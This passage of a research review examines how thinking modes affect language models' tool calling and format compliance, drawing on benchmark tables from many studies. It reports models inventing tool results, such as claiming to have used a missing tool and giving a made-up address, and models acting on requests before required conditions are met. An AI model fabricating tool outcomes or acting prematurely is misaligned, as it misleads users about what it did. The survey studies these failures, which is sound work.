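All five models did better with thinking, even though their chains were longer than Qi's largest budget. The gaps for the last two probably overstate the benefit, because those models were trained to think before every answer and closing the thinking block departs from that training. The three Qwen3 models are a fairer test because, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), their training covered both thinking and direct answers, with an empty thinking block as the signal for a direct answer. They gained between 2.5 and 5.5 points from thinking.

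Thinking matters even less when only one function is available. On the leaderboard's original single-function set, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about a point lower with thinking than without it. On a harder "live" set, they scored more than six points higher with thinking. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, an overall leaderboard score of 70.8 with thinking and 68.0 without, but this score includes multi-turn conversations. None of these models' scores collapsed as the Qwen2.5 models' scores did.

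Reasoning models sometimes reach a correct call and then change it to a wrong one. Oh and colleagues examined 119 wrong calls by Qwen3-4B-Thinking and found that in a substantial share of them the model had first worked out the right function and arguments. In one hotel request, it first set the room type to "suite with queen size bed" and then wrongly shortened it to "suite".

To measure how much accuracy this lost, they forced the model to answer at the end of every sentence and counted a request as solved if any answer was correct. Average accuracy across four splits rose from 85.8% to 94.2%. On the Multiple split, it rose from 96.5% to 98.5% with 94% fewer thinking tokens, which works out to about 60 per request, close to Qi's brief budgets. But this method, like the smallest-budget analysis, counts lucky answers as correct, and nobody knows in advance where to stop.

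### What a budget does in a reasoning model

A reasoning model may not reason for longer when given a larger budget. *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test with exact-match answers, gave one such model budgets of 1,000 to 20,000 thinking tokens, and the model used about 600 to 850 whatever the budget. Thinking raised its accuracy from 89% to 96% with the best prompt layout and from 37% to as much as 77% with the worst. The Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, used up whatever budget they were given, so Qi's curve gives no reason to expect that a generous limit alone would make a model like this one less accurate.

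A limit below the model's usual reasoning length changes what it writes. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, when Qwen3's thinking reaches the limit, the software inserts a sentence saying roughly that time is short and the model must answer, closes the thinking block, and lets the model answer from its reasoning so far. Qwen3 gained this ability from being trained in both thinking and non-thinking modes, not from direct training on it. Qi's script did something similar with models that lacked that training, so the Qwen3 family would be a natural choice for repeating the sweep with budgets from 8 to 512 tokens.

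Such a sweep has to count cut-off answers separately from wrong ones. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) ran four models with a range of budgets and looked for questions that a model got right at one budget but wrong at a larger one. For one model this happened on 11.7% of questions, but on only 3.3% once the study left out replies that hit the limit. Such truncation can't explain the collapse Qi found, because the function call always had its own 256 tokens.

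### Reasoning that ends without a call

Qi's script always prompted for the call after the reasoning, which kept the models from omitting it, as they can in ordinary use. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) asked standard Llama models to reason before deciding whether to use a tool. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Both models described the call to make but then produced almost no valid calls. This loss is much larger than any in the reasoning-model results above, and it did not come from choosing the wrong function or argument. Prompting for the call, as Qi's script did, might prevent much of it.

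Newer models can fail in a similar way because of the software that serves them. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of data extraction from electronics datasheets, Qwen3.6-27B planned its function call in the thinking block and then ended its turn without making the call. The study attributes a 23% error rate to how vLLM, the program serving the model, prepared prompts for thinking mode. With thinking switched off, only one error remained, and it was of a different kind.

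### Arguments that need calculation

Most of the evidence so far concerns requests whose arguments can be read almost directly from the text. *Where Should the Code Go?* (Saluru, Song and Kumaran, 2026) tested current reasoning models on a call that requires arithmetic. The model receives a history of a shop's deliveries and sales, followed by a schedule of future ones, and has to track the stock through all of them. It then returns five whole numbers in a single call. The scores below count a call as correct if all three of its numbers about the future are exact.

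The study compared low and high reasoning effort under two API settings. With a forced call, the model must call the answer function, while with automatic choice the call is optional. Each score comes from 192 calls.

| Model | Forced call, low effort | Forced call, high effort | Automatic choice, low effort | Automatic choice, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 76.0% | 34.9% | 86.5% | 93.2% |
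| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 99.5% | 92.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 66.1% | 73.4% | 68.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.1% | 66.1% | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 62.5% | 82.3% | 64.1% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.1% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 97.4% |

GPT-5.4 mini scored 41 points lower with extra reasoning effort when it was forced to call a function, about the same drop as Qi's 1.5B model had between 32 and 512 tokens. When the model could choose whether to make the call, extra effort raised its score by about 7 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro also lost heavily only when the call was forced, and 32 of its 192 high-effort calls contained no answer. Longer reasoning can't be the whole cause if the loss disappears when the call is optional. Saluru and colleagues don't establish why forced calls fail, and for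 the open models the company serving the model may be at fault. They also found that a score changed by 8.9 points when they repeated one test several days later, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

GLM-5.3 Flash gained about 20 points from high effort under both settings. gpt-oss-120b did not gain under either, partly because in 65 of its high-effort forced calls it reached the output limit of 16,384 tokens while still reasoning and never answered.

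Results for DeepSeek V4 Flash suggest that Qi's best budget shouldn't be applied to every function call. With the provider the study used, forcing the call effectively switched off the model's reasoning, which averaged 32 tokens instead of 1,695. Accuracy was 2.1% at low effort, compared with 99.0% when the model could reason before calling. Thirty-two tokens may be enough to pick the right function, but not to work through a dozen stock movements.

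## Reasoning models and standard models in tool use

In Qi's budget sweep and most of the other single-call tests, each request came with a function that could fulfill it. In practice, an assistant also receives requests that none of its tools can fulfill, questions it could answer without a tool, and tasks that take a dozen calls. The worst results for reasoning models come from requests that no tool can fulfill, where the correct response is to make no call.

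### Requests that no tool can satisfy

Yin and colleagues use two missing-tool tests. In the first, the application offers no tools, and the user asks for one by name. In the second, the application offers an irrelevant tool, and the user describes a need without naming a tool. The correct reply in both is to say that the necessary tool is missing. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to get a restaurant's address with a missing tool, the model replied that it had used the tool and gave an address in "Foodville, USA".

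The table shows the percentage of replies that counted as tool hallucinations.

| Models compared | No tool, standard | No tool, reasoning | Irrelevant tool, standard | Irrelevant tool, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 34.8 | 74.3 | 54.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 62.5 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
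| Qwen3-4B, separate standard and thinking models | 3.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, separate standard and thinking models | 3.7 | 6.1 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, separate standard and thinking models | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1 | 5.4 | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1 | 8.8 | 46.6 | 50.7 |

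All sixteen comparisons point in the same direction, which is more persuasive than the smaller gaps, some of which amount to about ten requests. But the size of the harm varies greatly, and only the last two rows isolate the effect of the thinking mode.

Qwen3-8B's increase with an irrelevant tool is 61 of the 296 requests, far too many to be chance. The prompt may explain part of the increase. In this test, the study used different system prompts for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Both prompts include an instruction to call functions if needed, and neither covers what to do when no function fits, but only the reasoning prompt includes an instruction to think before the call. In the no-tool test, where both had the same prompt, thinking raised the rate by 1.3 points for the 8B model and 3.7 points for the 32B model.

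DeepSeek-R1 judged the replies and was instructed to count a direct answer to the user's question as a hallucination, even if the reply contained no tool call. The hallucination rates therefore include some invented answers as well as invented or misused tools.

### Training with and without a thinking step

To find out whether thinking itself causes the problem, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks that require tools. For each task, the model made several attempts and each attempt earned a reward for success. With r for the reward of one attempt, a common form of this training computes an advantage:

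A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Yin and colleagues ran the training twice with the same data, reward and settings, once requiring a thinking block before each tool call and once having the model call tools directly. The table also includes two attempted remedies for the model that thinks first.

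| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Trained with thinking, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Trained with thinking, then preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

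Training without a thinking step made hallucination slightly more common, while training with one raised the rate to 90.2% when no tool was available. When the only tool was irrelevant, the judge flagged every reply. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed this problem. The same model's accuracy on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, and its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than 3 points.

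This is the strongest evidence that reasoning contributes to tool hallucination, but the two runs also differed in how much the model learned. Its reward rose by 0.23 with thinking and by 0.06 without. Every training task came with the tools needed to solve it, so the model could never earn an above-average reward by declining to act. A model that learned more from this training might call tools more readily in every situation, whether or not it was thinking. Testing an early checkpoint of the thinking version, at a reward of about 0.28, would help separate the effect of thinking from the effect of learning more.

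Another of their experiments counts at least partly against this explanation. They trained the same model on school mathematics without tools, and hallucination still rose in both tests as training went on. However, these problems also have answers, so this training didn't reward the model for admitting that a task was impossible either.

The 90.2% came from training a model to think before acting, on tasks where acting was always the right choice, so it does not measure the effect of turning on a thinking mode.

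### Changes inside the model

Yin and colleagues then looked for traces of the damage in the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes from its input. They compared the model before and after the mathematics training with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

K records how similar the representations of each pair of inputs are in one layer of the original model, L records the same for the trained model, and HSIC measures how strongly the two are related. A score of 1 means that training left the pattern of similarities unchanged. The score stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for the tool requests. Yin and colleagues infer that reasoning training disrupts how the model represents tool requests, even when the training has nothing to do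 with tools.

Their appendix weakens this account. When they repeated the comparison on the model trained to think before using tools, the score fell to about 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers for both tool tasks and mathematics. That model had the 90.2% hallucination rate, so a model can hallucinate severely even when the change doesn't fall mainly on tool requests.

Yin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell correct replies from hallucinated ones by the model's activations. It worked best on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. From layer 20 onward, its accuracy was more than 14 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. This modest signal shows where in the model the two kinds of reply differ but doesn't explain why, and they acknowledge that they don't have a complete causal explanation.

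### The price of preference training

Neither remedy restored the original model's behaviour. The warning in the prompt forbade tools "not explicitly provided to you" and had almost no effect. It could hardly have helped when the tool was irrelevant, because a model that uses an explicitly provided calculator for a weather question still obeys the warning. Constrained decoding would also allow this if it only restricted the model to real tool names.

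Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, reduced hallucination more. When the tool was missing, the preferred reply said so and the rejected one made up a result. In other pairs, the preferred reply made a correct call and the rejected one refused needlessly, to keep the model from refusing everything. The hallucination rate with no tool available fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, still well above the original 34.8%, and the model lost about half of the reward it had gained from training.

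Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". One preference-training run on one 7-billion-parameter model can't establish that general claim, and there is evidence against it.

### Why thinking can also help a model decline

In *D-CORE* (February 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using the Berkeley leaderboard. They reported that thinking helped the models recognise irrelevant tools and handle parallel calls, where one request needs several independent calls at once.

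They also compared Qwen3 with xLAM2, a family of standard models specialised for tool use. Qwen3-8B with thinking handled 79.1% of the irrelevant-tool requests correctly and xLAM2-8B handled 64.3%. At 32 billion parameters the two families were about level, at 75.8% and 76.7%. (The paper's tables disagree about which column holds these scores. The figures here follow its ablation table.)

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on worked examples of reasoning that it had generated itself, including examples in which no tool was appropriate. Its score for declining irrelevant tools rose from 79.1% to 89.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning then lowered the score to 84.5%. Yin and colleagues would predict a drop, but the score was still higher than before any of this training. A modified form of reinforcement learning kept it at 89.4%.

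The two studies can both be right because they define success differently. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes the leaderboard's test as checking whether the model recognises that it does not need the irrelevant tools to answer, so a model passes if it makes no call. Yin and colleagues chose requests that a model cannot complete without the missing tool, and counted a direct answer as a failure.

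If a user asks how full a car park is and the assistant has only a calculator, a reply that makes no call and invents a figure would pass the leaderboard's test but fail Yin and colleagues' test. Reasoning could produce both results by making bad calls rarer and invented answers more common. This is a hypothesis, because Yin and colleagues' published rates don't separate the two kinds of failure, but anyone with the replies they collected could check it by rescoring them under the leaderboard's rule.

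### Deciding whether a tool is needed

A model may also call a suitable tool for a question it could have answered itself. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduced a benchmark for this, When2Tool, in which the model always has a suitable tool and the tasks range from 20 + 20 to arithmetic on numbers in the trillions. One set of runs used an ordinary prompt, and another added an instruction to reason first about whether the tool was needed. That instruction tests prompted reasoning, not a thinking mode.

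Over 2,250 tasks, this reasoning cut Qwen3-14B's calls from 2,211 to 1,589 and its accuracy from 93.7% to 92.0%, which could be worthwhile if calls are expensive. Qwen3-4B made about half as many calls, but its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 83.4%. The Llama models almost stopped producing valid calls, as the single-call results showed.

The reasoning removed necessary calls along with needless ones. When also prompted to use tools sparingly, Qwen3-14B made 0.67 fewer calls per easy task than under the ordinary prompt, and its accuracy fell by 4.4 points. On hard tasks it made only 0.28 fewer calls per task, but its accuracy fell by 9.7 points. Accuracy therefore fell about five times as much per call removed on hard tasks as on easy ones.

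The information needed for a better decision was available before the model wrote anything. The study trained a simple classifier on the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly between 89% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. It also worked within each difficulty level, so it was doing more than separating hard tasks from easy ones.

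The study started each reply with a sentence based on the classifier's prediction, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." With no reasoning by the models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average across six models, though Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 9.8 points.

Prompted reasoning helped the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with tasks designed for a chain of three dependent tool calls. Its accuracy rose from 21.2% to 55.7%, while its calls fell from 1,180 to 345. The study suggests that reasoning helped the model plan the chain. But 345 calls are enough for at most 115 full chains, and the model solved about 250 of the 450 tasks, so it must have worked out many of the steps without calling a tool.

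### Tasks that take many turns

Xu and colleagues found that reasoning models did much worse when a task took several turns. The table includes τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline.

| Model | Leaderboard, multi-turn | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 43.1% | 36.6% |
| xLAM2-8B | 69.1% | 42.4% |
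| xLAM2-32B | 67.1% | 45.0% |
| D-CORE-8B (Qwen3-8B after further training) | 63.8% | 47.6% |

xLAM2, a standard model with 8 billion parameters, beat a reasoning model four times its size by 26 points on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks. xLAM2's developers built it for multi-turn tool use, so the gap doesn't show that reasoning hurt the larger model's performance.

Qwen3-8B failed a task in which a user wanted to set a travel budget of 50,000 RMB with a function that accepted only US dollars. The model's reasoning included converting the money before setting the budget, but it issued both calls at once, with the placeholder `exchanged_value` where the second call needed a number. D-CORE-8B made the conversion call, received the result of 7,142.86, and then set the budget.

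Xu and colleagues call this pattern "lazy reasoning", in which the model writes at length and keeps reconsidering but rarely breaks the task into steps that it then follows. To see whether length was related to success, they gave Qwen3-8B each request 20 times and examined the requests it got right exactly half the time, which largely removes differences in difficulty. On mathematics, correct answers were the majority within a range of longer chains. On multi-turn tool tasks, correct and incorrect attempts had almost the same distribution of lengths. For these requests at least, the extra text mostly did not help, but it was not clearly harmful.

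D-CORE's training taught the model to list subtasks and work through them in order. The share of its multi-turn errors that involved lazy reasoning fell from 45% to 6%, and its score nearly doubled. The 40,000 training examples also gave it practice with similar tasks, so better planning may not explain the whole gain. D-CORE-8B still reasons before it acts, so reasoning is compatible with good multi-turn tool use.

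### Current models with thinking on and off

In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models from early 2026 or before in both modes. Each of the 200 tasks requires the model to use tools while following rules, which are of seven types on average. In one task, the model must find out whether a certain monument is older than the telephone. It may call one of the tools only once, must call it before another tool, has at most 20 rounds and must end its answer with a full stop. A program checks each step and tells the model when it has broken a rule.

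The table gives the average of three runs. "Perfect" means the model solved the task without breaking any rule, and "solved" also includes tasks where it broke a rule and then corrected itself.

| Model | Perfect, thinking off | Perfect, thinking on | Solved, thinking off | Solved, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 18.2% | 20.3% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.2% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 22.8% |
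| Seed-2.0-Pro | 10.0% | 14.8% | 18.2% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 7.0% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.5% | 9.0% | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.2% | 10.5% | 19.0% | 19.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.0% | 8.2% | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 14.8% | 34.5% | 34.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.7% | 7.7% | 22.7% | 21.3% |

Seven of the nine models scored higher with thinking, though Gemini 3 Pro and o3 barely changed. OpenAI sells o3 as a reasoning model, so its "off" setting may only have shortened the reasoning.

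Ye and colleagues blame overthinking for the two exceptions. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 sometimes rewrote argument values that the prompt had specified. When they tried to correct an error, they could change several arguments at once, including ones that had been right. In the restaurant example, a model might fix the format of the time but also change the party from four to two, and no validator would catch the second change.

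The paper does not report how often this happened. Claude's perfect score fell by 0.7 points, or about one task in 200, which is within the variation between runs. Claude also corrected more of its rule violations with thinking on than off. Kimi's loss of 3 points, or about six tasks, is more likely to be real.

A higher overall score can also hide an increase in some errors. With thinking on, GPT-5.1 broke the limits on calls to individual tools less often, but it exceeded the limit on total calls significantly more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model planned its use of individual tools more carefully but also explored more.

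*CopT* (2026) used simpler function calls, from version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard, to test a method that shortens the chain of thought. Qwen3.5-2B scored 77.5% with its usual chain, which averaged 234 tokens, and 78.4% with one of 164 tokens. The gain is too small to mean much, but the model evidently did not need the extra tokens. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) points out that the functions in this version only return their arguments, so the scores measure how well a model writes a call, not whether it would complete a real task.

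The most recent comparison, *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, July 2026), includes a test of whether models hold back when they should. The paper uses 209 long Chinese conversations that end in a written reply rather than a function call. In one, a drug company has set formal conditions for quarantining a batch. The user presses for a quarantine plan although none of the conditions has been met, and the model should record what is pending without producing the plan. The scores give partial credit, weighted by each requirement's importance.

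| Model | All tests, thinking off | All tests, thinking on | Holding back, thinking off | Holding back, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 44.7% | 58.7% | 50.7% | 53.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.4% | 67.0% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.0% | 60.1% | 54.4% | 55.9% |
| Hy3 | 57.2% | 67.2% | 57.1% | 57.6% |
| Hy3 preview | 45.2% | 55.7% | 52.7% | 51.3% |

Thinking raised every model's overall score by at least 7 points but did little to stop models from acting prematurely. Similarly, in the tests with missing tools, thinking did not make models more likely to report that they couldn't proceed.

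Kimi K2.5 also scored lower with thinking (49.9%, down from 59.3%) on one of the other tests, which requires a model to use the latest value after a user has revised it several times. This failure resembles the rewriting of correct arguments in CCTU. Its successor, K2.6, improved with thinking from 61.5% to 68.8% on the same 35 tasks, so the problem may have been specific to K2.5.

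## Following written rules about format

A schema can't express everything a program or customer needs. Instructions such as "return only the JSON" or "keep the summary under 50 words" usually appear in the prompt as ordinary sentences, and nothing outside the model enforces them. Much of the case that reasoning harms exact output comes from tests of such instructions. Most of these tests ask for prose, such as a cover letter or a poem, so they are only indirect evidence about JSON records and function calls.

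Li and colleagues used two benchmarks, IFEval and ComplexBench. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine rules, and if a model breaks one rule, it automatically fails every rule that depends on it. Programs check some of these rules, and a language model judges the others.

### Large losses from prompted reasoning

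In the reasoning runs, the prompt included instructions to think step by step about the constraints and to write the thinking after one label and the answer after another. The table shows the percentage of rules each model followed, for a selection of the models.

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, prompted reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, prompted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
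| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |

Thirteen of 14 models scored lower on IFEval when prompted to reason, and all 14 scored lower on ComplexBench. The losses vary too much for an average to be useful. Llama 3-8B lost 16.2 points on IFEval but less than one on ComplexBench, although ComplexBench is the harder test. This suggests that reasoning did not make the model worse at following rules in general.

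The gaps are much smaller for models with built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% on IFEval with its thinking mode on and 90.6% with it off. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On ComplexBench, the two gaps were 0.8 and 0.1 points. The large losses therefore came from prompting models to reason step by step, and Li and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by choosing when the models should reason.

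### Which rules reasoning breaks

Li and colleagues read the replies to see which rules reasoning had affected. Reasoning often helped with valid JSON and Markdown, and with unusual demands such as using the letter q six times. One prompt required a cover letter that ended with a phone number and nothing after it. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put a full stop after the number. With reasoning, it first wrote that the number had to be the last text, then left the full stop out.

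Reasoning hurt compliance mainly with simple mechanical rules, such as word limits, lowercase text and bans on commas, often in prompts that also asked for creative content. At least one of the published examples is debatable, though. The prompt asked for a hotel advertisement without commas and told the model to repeat the request first, but the sentence telling it to do so contains a comma. The model copied that sentence along with the rest when it reasoned first, which broke the rule, and left it out when it answered directly.

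*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* tested five sizes of Qwen3 on IFEval with the thinking mode on and off, and gives pass rates for each type of rule. The table compares its results with the patterns that Li and colleagues described.

| Rule | Prompted reasoning (Li and colleagues) | Thinking mode (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | Helped | No stable effect |
| Answer from a fixed set of options | Not discussed | No stable effect |
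| Number of times a letter appears | Helped | Helped |
| Number of words | Hurt | Helped |
| Whole reply in quotation marks | Helped | Hurt |
| Exact repetition of the request | Mixed | Hurt |
| No commas | Hurt | Hurt |
| Lowercase only | Hurt | Hurt |

The two studies contradict each other on word counts and quotation marks. Prompted reasoning and a thinking mode may affect compliance with these rules differently, or the patterns Li and colleagues noticed while reading may not match the actual pass rates. The first two rows matter most for structured output, and neither study found consistent harm there.

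The Qwen3 study grouped nine rules whose pass rates fell with thinking, including the bans on commas and capitals. Thinking lowered the group's pass rate by 8.5 points, but this is weak evidence because the study selected the rules for that decline. The fairer test used four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, whose results the study had not used to group the rules. Thinking lowered their pass rates on the same nine rules by 5 to 10 points, but raised them by 11 to 20 points on five rules about counting and overall structure.

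These opposite effects largely cancel out in the overall score. Thinking changed the result for 10% to 20% of prompts in the Qwen3 models, but the share of prompts where the model followed every rule fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. Three of the four Hunyuan models improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points, and the fourth stayed level. Even the largest Qwen3 loss, in the 1.7B model, could be due to chance. In that model, 64 prompts went from right to wrong and 45 went from wrong to right (McNemar's test, p of about 0.07).

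Longer answers may explain some of the harm, since each extra sentence is another chance for a stray comma. When the study compared only pairs of answers with similar word counts, the 8.5-point loss shrank to about 2 points. But a model that breaks a rule by adding commentary also makes its answer longer, so this comparison excludes some of the failures it is meant to explain. The loss may be smaller when the answer is a code from a list, which leaves little room for extra text.

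### Rules that cover the reasoning text

In another of Li and colleagues' examples of harm, the answer obeyed every rule. The task was to write a haiku in Italian without commas. The haiku had none, but the thinking text before it did, and they counted this as a violation even though their stated method was to score only the answer. They evidently followed that method in at least one other example, where the reply had to begin by repeating the request and passed despite the thinking text before it. If they scored thinking text more than occasionally, they overestimated the harm.

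Models rarely apply format rules to their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with one rule, such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. The rule applied to the chain of thought in one run and to an explanation in the visible reply in the other. On average, the models obeyed the rule in 15.6% of chains and 57.3% of visible explanations. No model wrote its chain in JSON or entirely in capitals when told to, though gpt-oss-120b followed the JSON rule in 75% of its visible explanations.

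Most applications discard the chain of thought, so these failures don't affect them. But the failures matter to a developer who wants to store the chain as structured data or limit its length with a prompt instruction. Kwon and colleagues reduced the failures somewhat by training gpt-oss-20b on 238 examples with corrected chains. The model's compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%.

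### Attention to the rules

Li and colleagues propose that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the rules. Attention has a technical meaning here. When a model generates a token, each of its layers gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the result. The weight on token j is:

a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d)

Here q is a list of d numbers computed from the current token, k_j is a similar list computed from token j, and the sum runs over all earlier tokens, so the weights add up to 1. Each layer computes these weights several times in parallel, and Li and colleagues averaged the results.

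They had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that stated a rule. Constraint attention is the average weight on those tokens, where C is the set of marked tokens and |C| is their number:

α = (1 / |C|) × Σ_{j in C} a_j

They then averaged α over the answer's tokens and subtracted the reasoning run's average from the direct run's. The difference was usually positive, meaning that attention to the rules was lower after reasoning. In two small models whose results they plotted, attention also fell further when reasoning had made the answer worse, especially in the early and middle layers.

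A drop in this measure is almost inevitable. If a model spreads its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt and the first 20 tokens of an answer, each token gets 1/120 of the attention, or 0.83%. With 300 tokens of reasoning in between, each gets 1/420, or 0.24%, even if the model follows every rule. The measure also ignores copies of a rule within the reasoning, which a model can attend to instead of the original. In the cover letter example, Claude's thinking restated the rule about the phone number.

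Comparing helped and harmed answers gives better evidence, since both follow a chain of thought. Longer chains probably don't explain the lower attention in the harmed cases, because chain length had almost no correlation with the change in score for either model. But the extra tokens in an answer that exceeds a word limit also dilute attention, so low attention may be a result of some failures rather than their cause.

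A causal test would have to raise attention to the rules while the model writes its answer and count how many failures disappear. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which changing attention weights improved instruction following. This makes the explanation plausible but does not show that reasoning causes failures by reducing attention to the rules.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* reports a different intervention, activation patching, on rules that a model obeyed with thinking off and broke with thinking on. The study copied one component's internal activations from the successful run into the failed one and generated the reply again. The activations came from the model's processing of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. For 81 of 156 failures on exact-form rules, at least one such copy repaired the reply.

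This suggests that a long chain pushing the rule out of view is not the whole explanation, because turning on the thinking mode had already changed how the model processed the prompt. The evidence is weaker, however, because some of the repaired replies may have been so close to passing that almost any disturbance would have changed the result. When at least one copy could repair a failure, an average of 78% of the copies did.

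Some models also broke a rule after discussing it at length. The study used a search-ranking model to score how closely the thinking text related to each rule. For rules about counting and structure, the average score was 2.82 in the 39 cases that thinking made worse and 1.28 in the 73 that it improved, so the models probably did not fail those 39 simply because they forgot the rule.

### Longer and shorter chains

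Many structured tasks also require the model to work something out, so a shorter chain might improve the format while making the content worse. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, measured both effects with MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems that range from primary school to competition level. Each problem comes with one, two or three rules about the reply, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. For a reply with n rules, where I_i is 1 if the model obeyed rule i and 0 if it did not, the two scores are:

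- hard accuracy = I_1 × I_2 × … × I_n
- soft accuracy = (I_1 + I_2 + … + I_n) / n

A reply that obeys two of three rules therefore gets 0 for hard accuracy and 0.67 for soft accuracy.

The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, had a hard accuracy of only 50.71%. This score alone does not show that reasoning did harm, because the models were not also tested without reasoning. Adding the rules lowered mathematical accuracy for most models. Qwen3-14B, for example, solved 71.4% of the problems without rules and 64.3% with them.

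Replies with longer chains broke more rules, but harder problems could have caused both. Fu and colleagues therefore lengthened the chains themselves, adding the word "Wait" each time a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs tried to stop reasoning. On the easiest problems, soft accuracy fell steadily as they raised the number of additions from two to eight. This is direct evidence that extra reasoning can do harm, although it comes from one small model and 90 problems.

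They also trained the same model by reinforcement learning with different limits on reply length. Replies that exceeded the limit earned no reward, so a low limit encouraged short chains. The last column shows accuracy on separate sets of mathematics problems.

| Length limit in training, in tokens | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
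| 1,000 | 19.0% | 39.9% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 | 16.4% | 36.8% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 | 16.9% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 | 14.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |

With the shortest limit, the model obeyed every rule on eight more of the 420 problems than before this training, but its mathematics accuracy fell by 7.4 points. That is a poor tradeoff for any task where the content matters. With the longest limit, the model obeyed every rule on 12 fewer problems than before the training, and its mathematics accuracy rose by 3.7 points.

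The training method also matters. When Fu and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on another model's long chains, hard accuracy fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning instead lowered it to 10.5%, or to 14.5% with a small extra reward for using the reasoning tags. Some of the harm in reasoning models may therefore come from training that rewards correct answers but gives little or no weight to following instructions.

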